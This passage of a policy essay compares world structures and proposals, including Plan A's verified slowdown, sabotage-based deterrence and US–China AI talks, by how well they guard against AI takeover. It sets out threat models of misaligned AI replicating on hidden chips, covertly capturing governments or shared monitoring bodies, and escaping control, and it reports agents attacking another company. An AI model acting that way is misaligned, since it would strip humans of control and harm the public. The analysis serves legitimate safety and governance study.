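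If this worked, it could give much of the protection of both structures. Suppose it gave humans a 0.7 chance against both replication and hidden capture, 0.6 against drift and 0.2 against a fast strike. If it failed, it might be worse than having no agreement. The chances against replication and drift would fall back to 0.5, and the chance against capture would stay at 0.7 because the common machinery would still make capture easier. These figures are invented too.

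| Structure | Overall chance if replication is the likeliest mode | Overall chance if hidden capture is the likeliest mode |
|---|---|---|
| Single authority | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Separate states | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Joint action that works | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Joint action that fails | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Joint action that works is the best or almost the best choice in both columns, so it is attractive to anyone who does not know what the threat will be. If replication is the most likely mode, trying joint action is better than staying fully separate as long as it has more than a 17% chance of working, but it needs more than an 83% chance if hidden capture is the most likely.

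Joint action can fail if states agree too slowly. In the discussion of Buterin's essay, Kokotajlo said he wanted international coordination that would be a single power only in the sense that the UN Security Council is one. A commenter, Noah Weinberger, objected that each of the Council's five permanent members can veto a resolution and has used that power to protect itself or its allies. If each of five members had an independent 80% chance of agreeing to act, all five would agree only 33% of the time, but at least three would agree 94% of the time. A veto also lets an AI block a response by capturing just one member. Majority voting avoids that problem, but the majority might have to enforce its decision against a nuclear power. States could save time by deciding in advance what evidence would trigger which action.

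Holdouts are another danger, though states have overcome them before. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and banned trade in them with countries outside the treaty. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. If consensus failed, a two-thirds majority could tighten the timetable for all members. But industry found affordable substitutes for most of the chemicals, and no country expected the chemicals to help it win a war. A government that thinks advanced AI will decide the balance of power has a much stronger reason to stay out of a treaty.

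An attacker could capture the common machinery itself. From 1970 the American and West German intelligence services secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments. They rigged many of the machines so they could read the buyers' messages. Governments that buy a shared system for detecting rogue AI might likewise be buying it from the attacker.

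Computer security offers a partial remedy. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes seL4, a small piece of software at the core of an operating system that gives each component only the access it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one component doesn't get the others. A joint body could follow the same principle by passing on warnings without being able to switch off a member's sensors or command its troops. It would then be less useful to an attacker who captured it, but also slower to organise a response.

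### Plan A and a verified slowdown

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published the most detailed plan for joint action. *AI 2040: Plan A* is a recommendation, not a forecast, and describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It assumes the threat is a race that either produces superintelligence before anyone can control it or leaves a few people in charge of everyone else.

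The two governments would not have to trust each other. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote some of the material, explains the main steps:

1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them.
2. They trace the chips that already exist, using sales records and the enormous electricity use of large data centres. The plan's authors estimate that they could find 98.5%.
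3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each country's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop.
4. They raise a limit on AI abilities together, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the most brilliant humans.

Those AIs would work on alignment inside data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them.

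Plan A therefore tries to make several takeover modes less likely instead of preparing states to survive them. A slower takeoff would make a fast strike less likely, and rogue agents would have few chips to run on if governments knew where almost all of them were. The plan also limits economic rivalry. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese by 100%, the American economy would grow about ninefold relative to the Chinese one in ten years. Under the plan, both countries would confine the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties could monitor.

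Hidden capture is harder to judge. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would have several companies in several countries develop AI slowly and publish everything except the model weights, so outsiders could check their work. But two governments would control nearly all the chips. Other countries would have almost no vote, and would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. If each of the two governments had an independent 30% chance of being captured, there would be a 51% chance that at least one was captured and a 9% chance that both were. If only one were captured, the other's inspectors might expose it, but if both were, no third country would have much power to resist.

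Plan A spreads power for more than a decade. Around 2040, once governments are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide policy. Everyone's safety then depends on that one judgement about alignment. If it were wrong, the handover would itself be the takeover, and it would also take away the nuclear arsenals that might have let a state resist.

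The paper opposes waiting much longer, because the agreement might not last. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in 2026. The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran after less than three years.

A government could also cheat with the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might not find. The planners think the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage this way, but that depends on how quickly AI becomes more efficient. The hidden chips are about one sixty-seventh of the total, so once the computing power an AI needs has halved six times, they could do about as much as the whole stock can do today. This would take twelve years if each halving took two years, but only three if each took six months.

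Some readers of AI Futures Project's announcement think the plan does too little to prevent such gains. One argued that researchers would probably find and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict publication as they once restricted details of radar. But the planners want openness so that outsiders can check safety claims. Another reader pointed out that if American and Chinese inspectors both learned of such a method, each government could secretly use it. A third preferred to restrict the supply of chips far more tightly, which might by itself provide 15 to 30 more years. That would also slow the search for better methods if, as one participant estimated, about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on computing power.

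### Sabotage and denial

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using rivalry between states to restrain them. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. A state that tried to dominate the world through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks on AI training to strikes on data centres.

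The rivals would have reason to act whether they expected the project to succeed or to escape control, because either outcome would threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists. To make it more stable, they recommend that states explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see what happens inside them.

Separate states are an advantage here, because any capable rival can sabotage a dangerous project without first winning a vote. A world authority would have no outside rival to stop its own project. But sabotage works only if the rival notices the danger while the AI still depends on machines the rival can reach. Having more potential saboteurs also makes a mistaken attack more likely, possibly on the territory of a nuclear power. A misaligned AI that had captured a government's advisers could use sabotage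 to destroy the one project that might have produced a trustworthy rival AI.

The strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small hostile states. Governments would protect model weights from theft and track advanced chips, some of which could report their location. Companies would build their systems to detect and block harmful requests. Chip tracking would also make it harder for rogue agents to find hardware, though any state that failed to track its chips could still become a haven for them.

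The strategy's advice on competitiveness could make drift worse. Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command. They want humans to keep meaningful control, but competition would push armed forces to give it up. Their strategy therefore suits someone who mainly fears a bid for dominance or a terrorist attack, but offers much less to someone who fears that governments will gradually hand over power or that an AI will capture a government from within.

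### Hardening targets or hunting attackers

Vitalik Buterin prefers defences that "armor the sheep" to those that "hunt down all the wolves". He argues that hunting every attacker would require one dominant power to watch everyone, which can't work in a world without one. A strong AI could also take over the surveillance system and use it to attack. Cleaner indoor air and more secure software would give the AI much less to take over.

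Kokotajlo also prefers protecting targets when both methods would work, but he thinks hunting is sometimes the only practical option. Societies catch murderers because they cannot give everyone armour good enough to make murder impossible. He thinks superintelligence is similar. In his view, people might survive some weaker misaligned AIs, but the most powerful AIs at any given time have to be trustworthy.

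Hardening doesn't require anyone to choose a world structure first. An air filter removes a virus whether the building is in an independent state or a province of a world government. But hardening offers little protection against hidden capture or drift, in which the harmful decisions come from institutions that people already obey. To protect people from manipulation, Buterin suggested giving everyone an AI that runs on their own device and is loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone in the *AI 2027* ending Buterin was discussing.

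Hardening would also fail if attacks became much cheaper than defences. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* points out that releasing two pandemics at once could cost far less than preparing for both, and that missile defences are useless against a bomb in a shipping container. The essay concludes that a central authority must prevent others from getting such weapons. According to the essay, this authority would probably be the American and Chinese governments acting together, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Everyone else could still use AI for purposes such as medical research, but only through systems the authority monitored.

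The argument is strongest when many people could each cause a global catastrophe. If 1,000 groups had a weapon capable of this, and each had an independent 0.1% chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one did so would be 63% a year. A central authority with a 1% annual chance of being captured would have about a 40% chance of being captured within 50 years, which is a terrible risk but much smaller than the first.

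A reply to the essay disputes its views of weapons and power. The reply argues that small groups may be able to harm a great power but could not defeat one, and that their ability to harm it gives rulers a reason to respect them. Firearms, for example, made ordinary people politically important because a peasant could kill a knight. North Korea's rulers have nuclear weapons to protect themselves, but its citizens have nothing comparable to use against them. The essay predicts that at least some of the people in charge will care enough about others to give everyone a comfortable life, while the reply predicts that the desire to dominate will be stronger.

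The reply is persuasive about rifles, which can threaten a ruler without endangering everyone else, but much weaker about engineered pandemics, which cannot be aimed at an oppressive government. Even if attackers have the advantage, a world government is not the only way to restrain them. Kokotajlo thinks attack generally beats defence with AI, but still expects coordination between states to have a reasonable chance of working.

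### What the United States and China have agreed

Plan A depends on cooperation between the United States and China, and the two governments took small steps towards it in autumn 2026. In early September, Laurie Chen of Reuters reported plans for their first official talks devoted only to AI since Donald Trump returned to the presidency. American officials wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

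Later that month, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a direct channel for discussing AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both, along with a plan for the two countries' militaries to try to agree on a memorandum on crisis communication. But according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each government would tell the other.

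Participants in RAND's exercise on a global AI attack wanted such a channel in place before an emergency. It could help two governments that suspect each other, but neither can share information it does not have. In July, OpenAI took twelve days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Other countries would also need their own arrangements, as Australia's late discovery of the Medicare breach shows.

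Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both sides have agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This could slow competitive drift in the armed forces, though a person who merely rubber-stamps an AI's decisions would satisfy it. The understanding is unwritten, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how it will work.

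Bessent said that competition over AI would not affect the military understanding, but the US tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips in the same week. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that the two presidents remained far apart on wider rules. Plan A would require each country to let the other's inspectors into its data centres. So far, neither country has said publicly which incidents it would report.
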